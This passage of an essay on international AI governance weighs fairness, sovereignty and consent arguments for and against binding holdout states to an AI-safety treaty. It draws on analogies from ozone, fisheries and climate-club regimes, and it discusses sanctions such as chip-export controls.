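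Inducements also tend to go to the states whose participation matters most. MIRI considers it vital to bring in countries that own many advanced chips, so the latecomer can expect a generous offer. The renter has few chips and little to bargain with, although it may need the help more. A fair division would consider what each state gives up and what it can afford. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats benefit-sharing mainly as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront, but acknowledges that it matters for other reasons too.

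Supervised computing would reduce the renter's burden only if the renter could rely on the supply. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of public programmes that support AI in science, concluded that subsidised access to companies' models widens participation but increases dependence. Openly available models and regional computing centres address that dependence more directly. The coalition could put supervised clusters in Nairobi or Jakarta and train local staff to run them, with the same inspections as anywhere else. This would cost more than selling access from Virginia, but wouldn't obviously be less safe.

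Some provisions in the existing drafts are meant to divide burdens fairly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would base members' payments on the UN scale of contributions, which depends largely on national income. It would also allow supervised exceptions to the training cap for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. But the scale covers only the cost of running the agreement, not the much larger value of the industry that the latecomer gives up, and the exceptions would help only if latecomers got a reasonable number of them.

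### When everyone's survival is at stake

Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and anyone who agrees may find it absurd to haggle over fair terms. Suppose an agreement would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but would cost the latecomer more than its fair share, by 3 per cent of its national income. Most of its citizens would surely pay that to be so much safer. A government that let the agreement collapse over the 3 per cent would serve them very badly and endanger everyone else.

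The same reasoning applies to the leader. If it could offer fair terms for 1 per cent of its income, it would be at least as foolish as the poorer government to risk extinction to save the money. The threat of extinction gives both governments a strong reason to settle, but it doesn't show which of them should give way. If the threat counted only against the poorer government, the leader could demand almost anything.

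The appeal to survival also justifies only the terms that survival requires, such as inspections and a ban on superintelligence. It does not justify the leader's right to keep the profits from its closed models. There may be good safety reasons for not handing out copies of those models, but the leader could share the profits, or supply supervised access at cost, without making anyone less safe.

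Fair terms may also make the agreement work better. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the best argument for giving more states a part in AI governance is that no regime will be effective unless it is global. If unfair terms keep a latecomer out, they increase the danger. In an emergency, it might still make sense for states to sign first and negotiate their shares later, provided the agreement sets a date for doing so.

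### A smaller share or no duty at all

On Simmons's version of fair play, a state that gets less from a scheme owes it less. Klosko and Arneson make a fair division a condition of the duty, which suggests that an unfair scheme creates no duty. Applied strictly, that condition would excuse almost everyone, because no tax system or treaty divides its burdens perfectly. It seems more sensible to say that ordinary unfairness reduces what a state owes. The duty disappears if the terms are so unfair that the state would be better off with no agreement, or if those who wrote the rules have exempted themselves.

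A reduced share is easy to apply to money, since a state with unfairly high dues can pay part of them. It is harder to apply to dangerous activities. Suppose the three states adopt limits in proportion to existing capacity, which gives the latecomer 27 units, although a fair division would have given it 90. If the latecomer uses 90 anyway, the leader has little standing to call this unfair, because it is using 270 units when its own fair share was 200. But the three states together would then use 363 units, when only 300 are safe.

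The latecomer can answer the charge of free riding well, but its answer to the people it endangers is much weaker, at least if it knows that the leader won't cut back. It would do better to stay at 27 units and demand compensation for the missing 63. The renter's citizens, whose country got 3 units, were not responsible for the leader's greed and would be in as much danger as anyone if the latecomer went higher. For the same reason, no unfairness in the terms could entitle the latecomer to build a superintelligence.

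## Replies from sovereignty and self-determination

A government offered perfectly fair terms could still refuse them on the ground that the decision belongs to its own people. At least four arguments support such a refusal, and each works much better for some holdouts than for others. Several philosophers and lawyers reply that states have duties to co-operate that have little to do with fair play, and that self-determination itself requires some of these duties.

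### Protection for weak states

The most familiar defence of the consent rule is that weak states need it:

1. Some states are far more powerful than others.
2. If rules could bind a state without its consent, powerful states would write them to suit themselves.
3. Strong states wrong weak ones when they rule them in this way.
4. A right to refuse prevents this, because the weakest state has the same right as the strongest.
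5. So no rule should bind a state that has not consented to it.

Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, agrees that requiring every state's consent helps small states resist domination by large ones.

The best answer disputes premise 4. A right to refuse rules gives no protection against what other states do. Tuvalu's right to refuse a climate treaty, for example, doesn't protect it from sea-level rise caused by other states' emissions. Pavel argues that an unlimited right to refuse makes every state's sovereignty less secure, because all the others have the same right. She borrows from Kant's account of life without a government, in which people disagree about where one person's rights end and another's begin, the strong enforce their own view, and nobody can be sure that others will return their restraint. States have the same problems. Two days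 before adopting the law that let it board foreign fishing boats, Canada used its right to withdraw such disputes from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which left Spain with less protection.

Pavel also observes that the Security Council has enforced the court's rulings against Libya and Nigeria but not against the United States. This helps the other side too, because the Council is the one body that can bind nearly every state, and its record is roughly what we would expect if premise 2 were true.

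Weak states do need protection from domination, but either a veto for every state or a voting rule that no powerful group can dominate can provide it. The argument also gives little support to a powerful holdout, because small states such as Tuvalu are in no position to dominate it.

### The right to forgo a benefit

Fair play makes a benefit the basis of a duty. Defenders of self-determination can object to that directly:

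1. A people may decide what is good for it, even if it decides badly.
2. Anyone who binds a people to an agreement because it would benefit from it takes that decision away.
3. So a benefit to a people is never enough to justify binding it.

Lefkowitz's argument about unsolicited benefits relies on a similar idea. Pavel compares it to the rule against paternalism, under which adults may refuse things that would be good for them. The conclusion seems right in some cases. Norway, for example, may stay out of the European Union even if membership would make every Norwegian richer.

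However, a state that refuses to join often gives up other states' benefits as well as its own. Pavel points out that a law that stops someone from harming others is not paternalistic. Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, writes that sovereignty used to resemble owning a large estate, but is now more like owning a small flat in a tower block with two hundred families. A family in that block can refuse to pay for a roof garden, but it can't keep petrol in the hall cupboard on the ground that it doesn't mind the risk of fire. Similarly, a state that builds a dangerous AI system gives up safety on everybody's behalf.

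That answer doesn't apply to a state that neither builds nor hosts such systems. If its people would rather accept the risk than admit inspectors, they endanger hardly anyone else, so the argument still mostly holds.

### Disagreement between democracies

International lawyers often treat consent as the thing that makes a rule binding. Besson rejects this. She thinks international law has authority because states have a duty to co-ordinate on moral problems about which they disagree, where one common rule is better than none. A democratic state's refusal is an exception to that authority. The rule may still be valid law, but the state has no moral duty to obey it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

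1. States disagree, reasonably and persistently, about what is right.
2. Inside a democracy, majority voting settles such disagreements while treating citizens as equals.
3. No worldwide vote could do this yet, because people across the world don't have equal stakes in common decisions, and giving each state one vote would not treat people equally.
4. Requiring the consent of each democratic state is the best way available to give its people an equal voice.
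5. So a democratic state that refuses its consent is exempt.

A non-democratic state can't claim the exemption until it meets minimum democratic standards, and no state can use it to escape absolute duties such as the prohibition of torture. Consent also has to be free, fair and informed.

Besson considers the objection that shared problems such as health and the environment leave no room for refusal. She replies that the duty to co-ordinate comes first, and that democracies can act on moral reasons, so we shouldn't assume they will refuse out of self-interest. Democracies don't always refuse for selfish reasons, but the American campaign against the shipping charges is a discouraging example, and it is hard to tell a selfish refusal from a principled one.

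The best answer to her uses her own premises. She defines reasonable disagreement as disagreement among people who think in good faith. A government that accepts that a danger is real but stays out of an agreement to save money isn't disagreeing with anyone about what is right, so her argument does little to justify its choice. Premise 3 is also weaker for AI than for most subjects, because if a superintelligence could kill everyone, people's stakes in preventing it are about as equal as they can be.

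### Governments that answer to their citizens

Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, defends consent because of whom governments answer to:

1. Those who exercise power over people should answer to them.
2. For now, states are the only very large institutions that answer directly to people.
3. International bodies therefore answer to people only through states.
4. So an international rule that a state has not accepted governs people who had no say in it.

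The obvious difficulty is that many governments do not speak for their people. Pavel gives the example of Rodrigo Duterte, who as president of the Philippines ordered the police to shoot suspected drug traffickers. Thousands died without a trial. When the International Criminal Court began to investigate, the government withdrew from the court. The withdrawal was an ordinary exercise of state consent, but it mainly protected the president from accountability for the deaths of his own citizens. That protection was temporary, since the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member, and it took him into custody in March 2025. Duterte had won an election, so the problem isn't confined to dictatorships.

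Christiano accepts much of this. He thinks a state's consent has moral force only when the state is highly representative of its people. Álvarez objects in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* that Christiano still underrates the constraints that international legitimacy places on national democracies.

Even a perfectly democratic government answers only to its own voters. If it allows an AI project that might kill everyone, people in Bolivia have as much at stake as those voters but no say. Premise 1 then counts against leaving the decision to one electorate. The argument from accountability is strongest when a decision mainly affects the people who make it, and building a superintelligence could affect everyone.

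### Aims that states may not decline

Christiano limits states' freedom to refuse, because he thinks some aims are morally mandatory: international security, the protection of people from widespread human rights abuses, the avoidance of global environmental catastrophe, the relief of severe poverty and a decent system of trade. He argues that any moral theory that takes people's basic interests seriously would support these aims, and that all states have endorsed them. Since no state can achieve them alone, joining the effort is not optional in the way that joining a club is.

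States still have some freedom to refuse, because nobody knows for certain how to achieve these aims, and countries can learn by trying different methods. But a state that refuses a treaty with a mandatory aim owes the others an adequate explanation. It has to give reasons for thinking that the treaty would not help and that some alternative might be better, or else that the cost would be crushing or severely unfair. The explanation doesn't have to be correct. It does have to be one that reasonable people could hold, and three kinds fail:

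- An irrational explanation contradicts the vast majority of scientific opinion.
- An unscrupulous explanation amounts to free riding on what others contribute, or to refusing any share of the work.
- A morally self-defeating explanation insists on a different plan when doing so would wreck one that serves everyone's aims.

The same test applies to a state that leaves an agreement. If its explanation fails, other states may press it to co-operate and in some cases coerce it.

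A state has to help because the aim is mandatory, whether or not it has gained anything from the others' efforts. Free riding, which appears on this list, is a bad excuse for not helping rather than the source of the duty.

The list dates from 2015 and doesn't include preventing an AI catastrophe. That aim could come under international security, and if the danger is real, people's interest in surviving is as basic as any. But Christiano's case on climate relies partly on a treaty that nearly all states joined to show that they accept the aim of avoiding a climate catastrophe. They have joined nothing comparable on superintelligence.

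His case for experiment also applies only partly to AI. Countries could usefully try different inspection methods or rules on who pays for damage, but they can't each try a different policy on building superintelligence and compare the results if one failure would kill everybody. Uncertainty about how to restrain AI is therefore a good reason to allow several competing agreements, but a poor reason for a state with dangerous projects to stay out of all of them.

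### Authority shared among peoples

Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, asks what would make a powerful climate authority legitimate. She means by this that the authority may make rules and attach significant costs to breaking them, and that others must not interfere. The definition leaves open whether states always have a duty to obey, so it mostly concerns liability to pressure, although she later describes the authority's laws as binding on all peoples. She thinks such an authority would be legitimate if it met four conditions:

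- The world needs it to define and enforce morally mandatory co-operation that secures equal self-determination for individuals and peoples.
- Its laws meet minimum standards of justice.
- A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples has approved it.
- Its powers are limited, so that each people can still arrange its own institutions according to its own values.

Critics of international authority usually appeal to self-determination, and Stilz starts from the same value. She thinks it matters because people have a strong interest in not being coerced by a power that has no connection with their own judgments. She voted for John Kerry in 2004 but accepted George W. Bush as president because she accepted the constitution under which he won. If a foreign army had installed Bush, it would have wronged her, even though the president would have been the same man.

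Since everyone has this interest, each people must respect it in others. Self-determination doesn't include a right to make other people's countries uninhabitable, and Stilz concludes that the high emissions of industrialised states are not an internal matter. The same reasoning covers an AI project that might kill foreigners.

She thinks the duties are too vague for whoever understands the problem best to be entitled to enforce a solution. Peoples can disagree in good faith about whether to limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees, how much more past emitters should do, and how poor a country must be to be exempt. If a few great powers (she mentions the United States, the European Union and China) settled these questions and imposed their answers, they would become legislators for the world and would be telling everyone else that their judgment did not count. She would object even if the rules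 worked, much as most people would object to a benevolent dictator who kept good order.

MIRI's proposed AI agreement is open to this objection because of the powers it gives the United States and China. Countries that join have accepted the arrangement. What the members may do to outsiders depends on whether they are defending themselves or legislating. Stilz remarks that someone trying to stab another person can't complain of alien coercion when the victim holds him back. Likewise, states that stop a project which might kill everyone are defending themselves, and they don't need a vote of the world's peoples first. But somebody also has to set the limit at 10²⁴ operations, decide that any larger run counts as dangerous, and choose which hospitals get exemptions. Those decisions are legislation, and on Stilz's view two governments can't legislate for everybody else.

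Stilz suggests that a law might need a majority of peoples in both the Global North and the Global South, or in every region. Suppose there are 50 northern representatives and 140 southern ones. A law would need at least 26 northern votes and 71 southern ones. Neither a single holdout nor the United States and China together could block it, but any 25 northern representatives could, though they are only 13 per cent of the total. This would protect weak states as a group, but it would give less protection to a small country whose neighbours all vote the other way.

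Christiano is warier of majority rule among states because it ignores their different sizes and could impose laws that don't fit a country's legal system. If the Chinese and the Vietnamese voted together on a treaty between their countries, the Vietnamese would have little influence on the result.

Applying the scheme to AI raises a difficulty about who represents China. Stilz would let a state authorise the institution only if it protects basic justice at home, responds to public opinion and has some way for its people to remove the government's authority. The state would not need Western-style elections. Where a government fails this test, surrogates, such as people from major civil society groups, would speak for its citizens. If China's government fails, an AI agreement would still need its cooperation, because surrogates can't close a data centre. The members might then have to treat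 as a partner a government that, on Stilz's account, has no standing to speak for its people. They could defend this as the only way to remove the danger, but it would be harder to defend as legitimate lawmaking.

Time is another difficulty, because Stilz describes institutions for the farther future and leaves aside how to bring them about. People who fear a superintelligence within a few years can't wait for a world assembly. Her condition that the authority be limited is easier to apply now. It would leave each people to decide whether its courts or schools use AI. It also makes MIRI's ban on research into more efficient training harder to justify than its cap on giant training runs, because the ban reaches much further into a country's universities.

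### Duties to co-operate and to listen

Christiano and Stilz make moral arguments, whereas Criddle and Fox-Decent (2019), in *Mandatory Multilateralism*, claim that existing law limits a state's freedom to act alone. They identify at least five areas in which international law requires states to act together: rival claims to territory, conflicting legal entitlements, the management of common resources, threats to peace and security, and grave human rights abuses and international crimes. They argue that states must do so because their policies have to be compatible with their equality and their joint stewardship of some things. They test the theory on the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the South China Sea dispute and Bolivia's case against Chile over access to the Pacific. Their *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* (2026) extends the duty to matters of international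 concern generally, even where no treaty applies.

Dangerous AI would fit most naturally among threats to peace and security. But a duty to cooperate is weaker than a duty to accept the result, because states can be obliged to negotiate and still fail to agree. Courts may not find even a duty to negotiate. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice rejected Bolivia's claim that Chile was obliged to negotiate Bolivia's access to the sea.

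According to a commentary in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti's core position is that all people have equal moral worth, so a government has to justify leaving foreigners out of the group for whom it acts. In his own summary for Opinio Juris, he lists some minimal duties that follow. A government should take foreigners' interests into account, give a voice to everyone its policies affect, and accommodate foreign interests when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some loss. It has these duties whether or not other governments fulfill theirs, although their conduct can be relevant to what it decides.

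The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing future generations in its 2025 climate opinion. Benvenisti (2026) argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports his theory in several respects, since it requires states to take others into account and rejects a purely domestic view of their responsibilities.

Under trusteeship, the countries furthest ahead in AI would have the heaviest duties. The American and Chinese governments would owe Kenyans a hearing about superintelligence now, before any agreement exists and regardless of what any holdout does. But granting a hearing would not oblige either government to stop developing it. The duty to bear costs in a catastrophe might oblige them to stop, but it is the least definite part of the theory.

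### A state that gains nothing and a state that doubts

Suppose a cold, mountainous country expects to benefit from global warming because its harvests will improve and it has no coast. Other countries' emissions cuts bring it no net benefit, so fair play gives it no duty to join them. But its own emissions help to flood other people's land, which Stilz and Christiano consider enough to create that duty.

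A sincerely sceptical state is different, because it may benefit a great deal without believing that it does. The table compares what each view requires of the two states, assuming the agreement's terms are fair.

| View | A state that gains nothing | A sincere sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Lefkowitz | No fair-play duty | No fair-play duty |
| Klosko | No duty if the members cannot show a benefit | A duty if the members prove the benefit |
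| Christiano | A duty to join, unless the cost is crushing or severely unfair | May refuse if the doubt is reasonable and it makes a good-faith effort |
| Stilz | Liable to pressure from a legitimate authority | Liable to pressure once a public process shows its refusal to be unreasonable |
| Criddle and Fox-Decent | A duty to co-operate, though perhaps not to join | The same |
| Benvenisti | A duty to consider and hear foreigners | The same |

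Stilz is less clear about a state that has reasonable doubts and is outvoted. The law would bind that state, but her defence of coercion concerns states that refuse on unreasonable grounds.

Almost every state gains something from preventing AI from causing human extinction, but a state could still lose on balance if it gave up a huge industry for a very small reduction in the risk to its own people. Arneson and Cullity would then say that fair play does not bind it. The duties of justice would still apply to such builders and hosts, because their industry endangers everyone else.

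Unlike the duty not to harm others, fair play forbids a state outside the agreement from training even a harmless medical model above the members' limit. An authority that met Stilz's conditions could also forbid this by making the limit law for everyone.

### Where four governments stand

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He described worry about existential risk as one of several ideological fixations impeding progress, and appealed to national independence and sovereignty. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance, so the American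 objection was evidently not to all international enforcement.

Opinion in Washington has since moved, but mostly towards national rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law, and each would put the regulator inside the US Commerce Department.

China's official position is more favourable to international institutions. In July 2025 its premier proposed a world organisation for co-operation on AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves itself) could threaten human survival. But China also insists on respect for national sovereignty, and its support for an organisation does not mean it would let that organisation overrule it.

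Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. By 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The compact would be an agreement among willing governments.

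India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026. Its main concern is access to the leading models, so it could support restraint that guaranteed access, but it would have good reason to oppose an arrangement that the United States and China had settled between themselves.

None of these positions includes an authority that could bind a state against its will. Britain and China now describe the danger from AI in terms that would make preventing it a mandatory aim if most governments agreed. Such agreement would bring AI closer to the status of climate change in Christiano's argument, but as of late 2026 AI does not yet have that status.

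### When doubt is unreasonable, and who may judge

Stilz thinks it is clearly unreasonable for a state to refuse to justify emissions that it doesn't deny harm other people. Her example is the first President Bush's remark in 1992 that "the American way of life is not up for negotiation". She is more sympathetic to a poor country that insists on burning coal because it has no other source of energy, unless others have offered to help it build one. By analogy, a latecomer could reasonably refuse an AI agreement that cut it off from medical models, unless the members offered it supervised access.

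Doubt about AI risk is harder to assess. Under Christiano's test, an explanation is irrational if it contradicts the vast majority of scientific opinion. The surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite show researchers divided, so a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent shares its view with reputable researchers. A government that calls the whole concern an ideological fixation has a much weaker case, though it still isn't contradicting a vast majority. Doubts about the remedy, such as whether a cap on computing would work for long, are easier to defend.

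But a low estimate of the danger doesn't settle what a state may do. Suppose a government with 4 per cent of the world's people thinks its superintelligence project has only a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 8 million lives, nearly 7.7 million of them foreign. The government might reply that the project would probably also cure diseases abroad. That could be a good argument, but the government should at least have to present it to the foreigners concerned, as Benvenisti's duty of voice requires. To avoid the question, it would have to believe that the risk was practically zero, which is much harder to defend than believing that the risk is low.

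A government's conduct can also show whether its doubts are sincere. A sincere sceptic should be able to say what evidence would change its mind, and should have little to fear from outside scientists who want to look for it. If a government tells the United Nations that the danger is imaginary while its own security officials keep its strongest models off every network for fear of losing control of them, others can fairly conclude that it doesn't believe what it says. A refusal that was reasonable in 2025 may also stop being reasonable after another two years of evidence, so a government should have to defend it again.

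The remaining problem is who decides. The holdout would be judging its own case, but so would the members, who want it to join. A holdout with a veto can block the Security Council, and the International Court of Justice cannot rule against a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. A scientific panel could settle some of the factual questions. The UN General Assembly created one for AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

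Scientists can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk one country may impose on others. Stilz would require a public process to show that a state's refusal is unreasonable before anyone coerces it, and her proposed assembly of peoples would be the natural place for that process. Until something like that exists, the members of an AI agreement could at least publish their evidence, let the state outside it respond before neutral governments, and submit their own largest projects to the same examination.

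## What others may do to a state that refuses

Even if a panel of neutral governments found a holdout's reasons worthless, the members of the agreement would need a further argument to show that they would be justified in forcing it to comply, because being wronged does not always give someone the right to use force. For example, a man who promises to help his sister move house and then stays in bed wrongs her, but she may not force him to help.

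Hart's version of fair play offers some support for coercing a state that refuses. It gives those who have kept the rules "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited, and Hart thought that rights are the part of morality that people may properly use force to uphold. On his view, then, the members' complaint against a state that benefits but stays outside is at least the kind that could justify coercion. Nozick doubted this, because he did not think that a right to have someone do something always brings a right to force him to do it.

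Hart's right also covers only similar restraint. Members that have given up large training runs could ask a holdout to give them up too, but not to hand over its oil or change its government. Hart was thinking of groups whose rules can authorise officials to enforce them. His principle doesn't settle who may act when there are no officials, how severe a penalty may be, or what happens if a holdout denies having benefited. In the case of Jones and the well, the neighbours could reasonably lock the pump but not take his car.

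### What the law requires for each measure

The mildest measure is to withhold something that the members never owed the holdout. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion, and a state may use it even if the other state has done nothing wrong. A government can end aid, refuse visas or close its research programmes to outsiders. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, because a state may stop trading when it sees fit unless it has promised to continue. But the embargo did breach a friendship treaty between the two countries.

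Most states have promised, as members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to generally treat one another's goods no worse than anyone else's and not to simply ban imports or exports. Trade limits on a holdout therefore need a legal exception, even though the holdout need not have broken any obligation. Article XX of the WTO's main agreement on goods allows measures that protect human life or conserve natural resources, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions. Article XXI allows some measures that protect essential security interests.

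Negotiations on a plastics treaty have shown how unsettled the law is on restricting trade with non-members. IISD's *Why Trade Matters in the Plastic–Pollution Treaty Negotiations* maintains that WTO law prevents discrimination based on membership of an environmental agreement. SPREP's *WTO consistency compatibility with Plastics Treaty* (2023), a briefing from the Pacific islands' environmental organisation, states that WTO principles do not stop a treaty from prohibiting or restricting trade. WTO case law suggests a middle position, in which a trade restriction is easier to defend if it depends on a country's conduct rather than on whether it has joined a treaty. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as the United States did. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that admitted shrimp from countries whose programmes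 were comparably effective.

Some sanctions go further and break an obligation that the sanctioning state owes. It might seize a foreign central bank's reserves, for example, or turn away an airline that has a treaty right to land. International law permits these countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law, and they must be proportionate and not involve force. To use them against a state that has merely declined to sign an agreement, the members would have to show that it had violated some other obligation, such as the customary duty to prevent serious harm across borders. The UN Security Council can order sanctions without such a breach, but it must find a threat to the peace.

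The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Other states may not attack a state merely for breaking a treaty, let alone for declining to join one.

### The ozone treaty's trade rules

The Montreal Protocol's rules on trade with states outside the treaty, in UNEP's *Article 4*, took effect in stages. From 1990 each party had to ban imports from those states of the original controlled substances, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, and from 1993 it had to ban exports to them as well. The parties also had to list products containing the substances and ban imports of those products from outsiders, and to consider doing the same for goods made with the substances but no longer containing any. They agreed to discourage exports to outsiders of technology for making the substances, and to stop subsidising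 such exports, but exempted equipment for recycling or replacing the substances.

A state can avoid the bans without joining the treaty. Paragraph 8 allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the non-party fully complies with the control measures and has submitted data to show this. The bans can also apply to a state that has joined. Under paragraph 9, a party that has not accepted the controls on a newly added chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

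Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the rules were meant to stop outsiders from gaining a competitive advantage and CFC factories from moving to their territory. The rules therefore took away the profit from free riding and stopped outsiders from undoing what the members had achieved. The second reason for the rules applies even to a government that sincerely thinks the ozone layer is in no danger.

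### Fishing grounds that outsiders may not use

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers fish such as tuna and cod that migrate long distances or cross the edge of national waters. Regional organisations set the catch limits. Under article 8, only states that belong to the relevant organisation, or agree to apply its conservation measures, may use the fishery. A state that does neither must not license its ships to fish there, and the organisation's members must take lawful steps to deter ships that do. Inspectors from one party may board another party's ship on the high seas, even if the ship's home state does not belong to the organisation.

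This rule rests on consent, because the agreement binds only its parties, of which there are about ninety. Each has promised in advance to keep its ships out of any regulated fishery whose rules it will not apply. A state outside the agreement can still invoke the freedom to fish on the high seas, subject to a general duty under the law of the sea to co-operate in conservation. The parties have to rely mainly on closing their ports and markets to its ships.

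Excluding free riders works unusually well in fishing. Suppose five fleets each cut their catch from 30,000 tonnes to 20,000 so that a stock can recover, and a sixth arrives to catch 30,000. The sixth fleet is taking fish that exist because the others held back, and keeping it out stops this. Other states cannot exclude a country from a stable climate in the same way.

But exclusion is fair only if newcomers can join on reasonable terms. The agreement requires the organisations to admit states with a real interest in the fishery, and to consider developing countries' needs when deciding newcomers' shares. They must also consider existing fishing patterns, which favours the fleets that helped to deplete the stock, and an AI agreement could put latecomers at a similar disadvantage.

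### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a trade penalty for states that stay outside an agreement whose benefits nobody can withhold from them. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members, however much carbon was emitted in making it. Nordhaus thought duties on carbon content would be complicated and would cover too few of a country's emissions to persuade it to join. The European Union does base its border charge on carbon content. The charge, which began to apply in January 2026, covers steel, cement and a few other goods, and gives credit for any carbon price that producers have already paid.

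Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and modelled which of them would join a climate club at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. With no tariff, no club that made serious cuts was stable. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even the 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

Suppose a country sells $100 billion of goods a year to the club, and the cuts that a $25 carbon price requires would cost it $2 billion. If its exporters have to absorb the tariff, a rate of 1 per cent costs them $1 billion and the country stays out, while a rate of 3 per cent costs them $3 billion and it joins. If the cost of cutting each further tonne rises in proportion to the tonnes already cut, the total cost grows with the square of the carbon price. A $100 price would then cost the country 16 times as much,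 or $32 billion, and the club would need a tariff above 32 per cent. If the club contained only a third of the country's customers, the 3 per cent tariff would cost about $1 billion, which is too little to make the country join even at the $25 price.

In Nordhaus's model, modest tariffs also benefit the large economies that impose them, which makes the threat believable. This benefit gives members a motive to find that an outsider has failed to do its share. A tariff on all goods from non-members would conflict with existing trade law, so Nordhaus wanted governments to amend that law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. The states facing the tariffs would have to agree to the amendment or be outvoted.

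### Whether pressure has raised membership

No climate club of Nordhaus's kind exists, so the evidence comes from other environmental treaties. In *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*, Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) examined 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 and counted how many states joined each one after it came into force. Among agreements of the same length and age, each additional provision restricting trade was associated with about 15 per cent more later accessions. Provisions that encouraged trade had no clear effect. As one explanation, Morin and colleagues suggest that governments and businesses react more strongly to a threatened loss than to a possible gain.

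This study is moderate evidence at best. The estimated effect fell by more than half and became only weakly significant when the analysis allowed for the number of original members. The study's measure also covers many kinds of restriction, such as quarantine rules and limits on what countries may produce. Only 23 of the agreements in the study regulate imports from non-parties, and 32 regulate exports to them. The study is therefore better evidence about treaties that restrict trade in general than about penalties for staying out.

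The Montreal Protocol is the most famous success, with 151 states joining after it took effect in 1989. Its bans on trade with non-parties probably helped, particularly with countries that imported the chemicals. But Kurt Beron and two other economists have disputed that the bans made joining more attractive, and there are other good explanations. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for that money. Substitutes were also becoming available, and some companies that had opposed the treaty now wanted stricter controls because they sold the replacements. The first import ban took effect in the same year the parties agreed on the fund, so the timing doesn't show which of the two led states to join.

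As more states join a treaty, an outsider can gain reasons both to join and to stay out. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled how one government's decision to ratify can speed up or delay another's. Under an ozone treaty with a trade ban, each new member closes another market to outsiders. But each new member also protects the ozone layer a little more, and outsiders benefit without contributing, so the trade penalty has to outweigh a growing incentive to stay out.

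Atlantic tuna provides clearer evidence, because governments tried persuasion first. Many fishing ships sail under flags of convenience, which their owners buy from countries with low fees and few rules. DeSombre (2005) reports in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience* that efforts to persuade these countries to join fishing agreements had little success. The members of the Atlantic tuna commission then restricted imports of tuna from non-members' ships. The ships' owners pressed the governments whose flags they flew, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone all reformed their fishing practices and joined.

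However, a state that joins an agreement may still not comply with it. *Flags for Sale* tested 38 possible reasons why ship owners prefer some flags to others. The popular flags belonged mostly to countries that did little to help manage shared fish stocks, whether or not those countries had ratified the main agreements. If a flag state does reform, ship owners can also buy another flag.

### The AI coalition's penalties

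MIRI expects its proposed coalition to depend heavily on control of the chip supply. American companies design most AI chips, and a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them. A Dutch company is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits, and three Korean and American companies make most of the memory they need. If these countries and China joined, an outsider could hardly build a modern chip. The coalition would refuse to sell the outsider chips, chipmaking equipment and some raw materials, and the outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out.

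Cutting off an outsider's supply of new chips would work for a while, but perhaps not for decades. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, 59 per cent would be left after five years. Its researchers could offset the loss by making training about 11 per cent more efficient each year, far less than the recent worldwide improvement of threefold a year. MIRI accepts that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

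The plan's ban on AI services from non-member countries is meant to stop companies there from undercutting coalition companies by skimping on safety. The ban resembles the ozone rules, but MIRI's outline has no equivalent of their paragraph 8. Such a clause would let an outsider keep selling if inspectors confirmed that it observed the same limits. It would also make the ban easier to defend under trade law and fairer to a state such as Taiwan, which might accept the limits without being able to join.

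Other measures target individuals. The draft's ban on helping prohibited research would also apply to members' citizens abroad, and researchers who emigrated to continue it would risk arrest. A state may generally punish its own citizens for what they do abroad, so this does not depend on the host country having any duty. Arresting a foreigner who had worked only at home, in a country that permitted the research, would be much harder to justify. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

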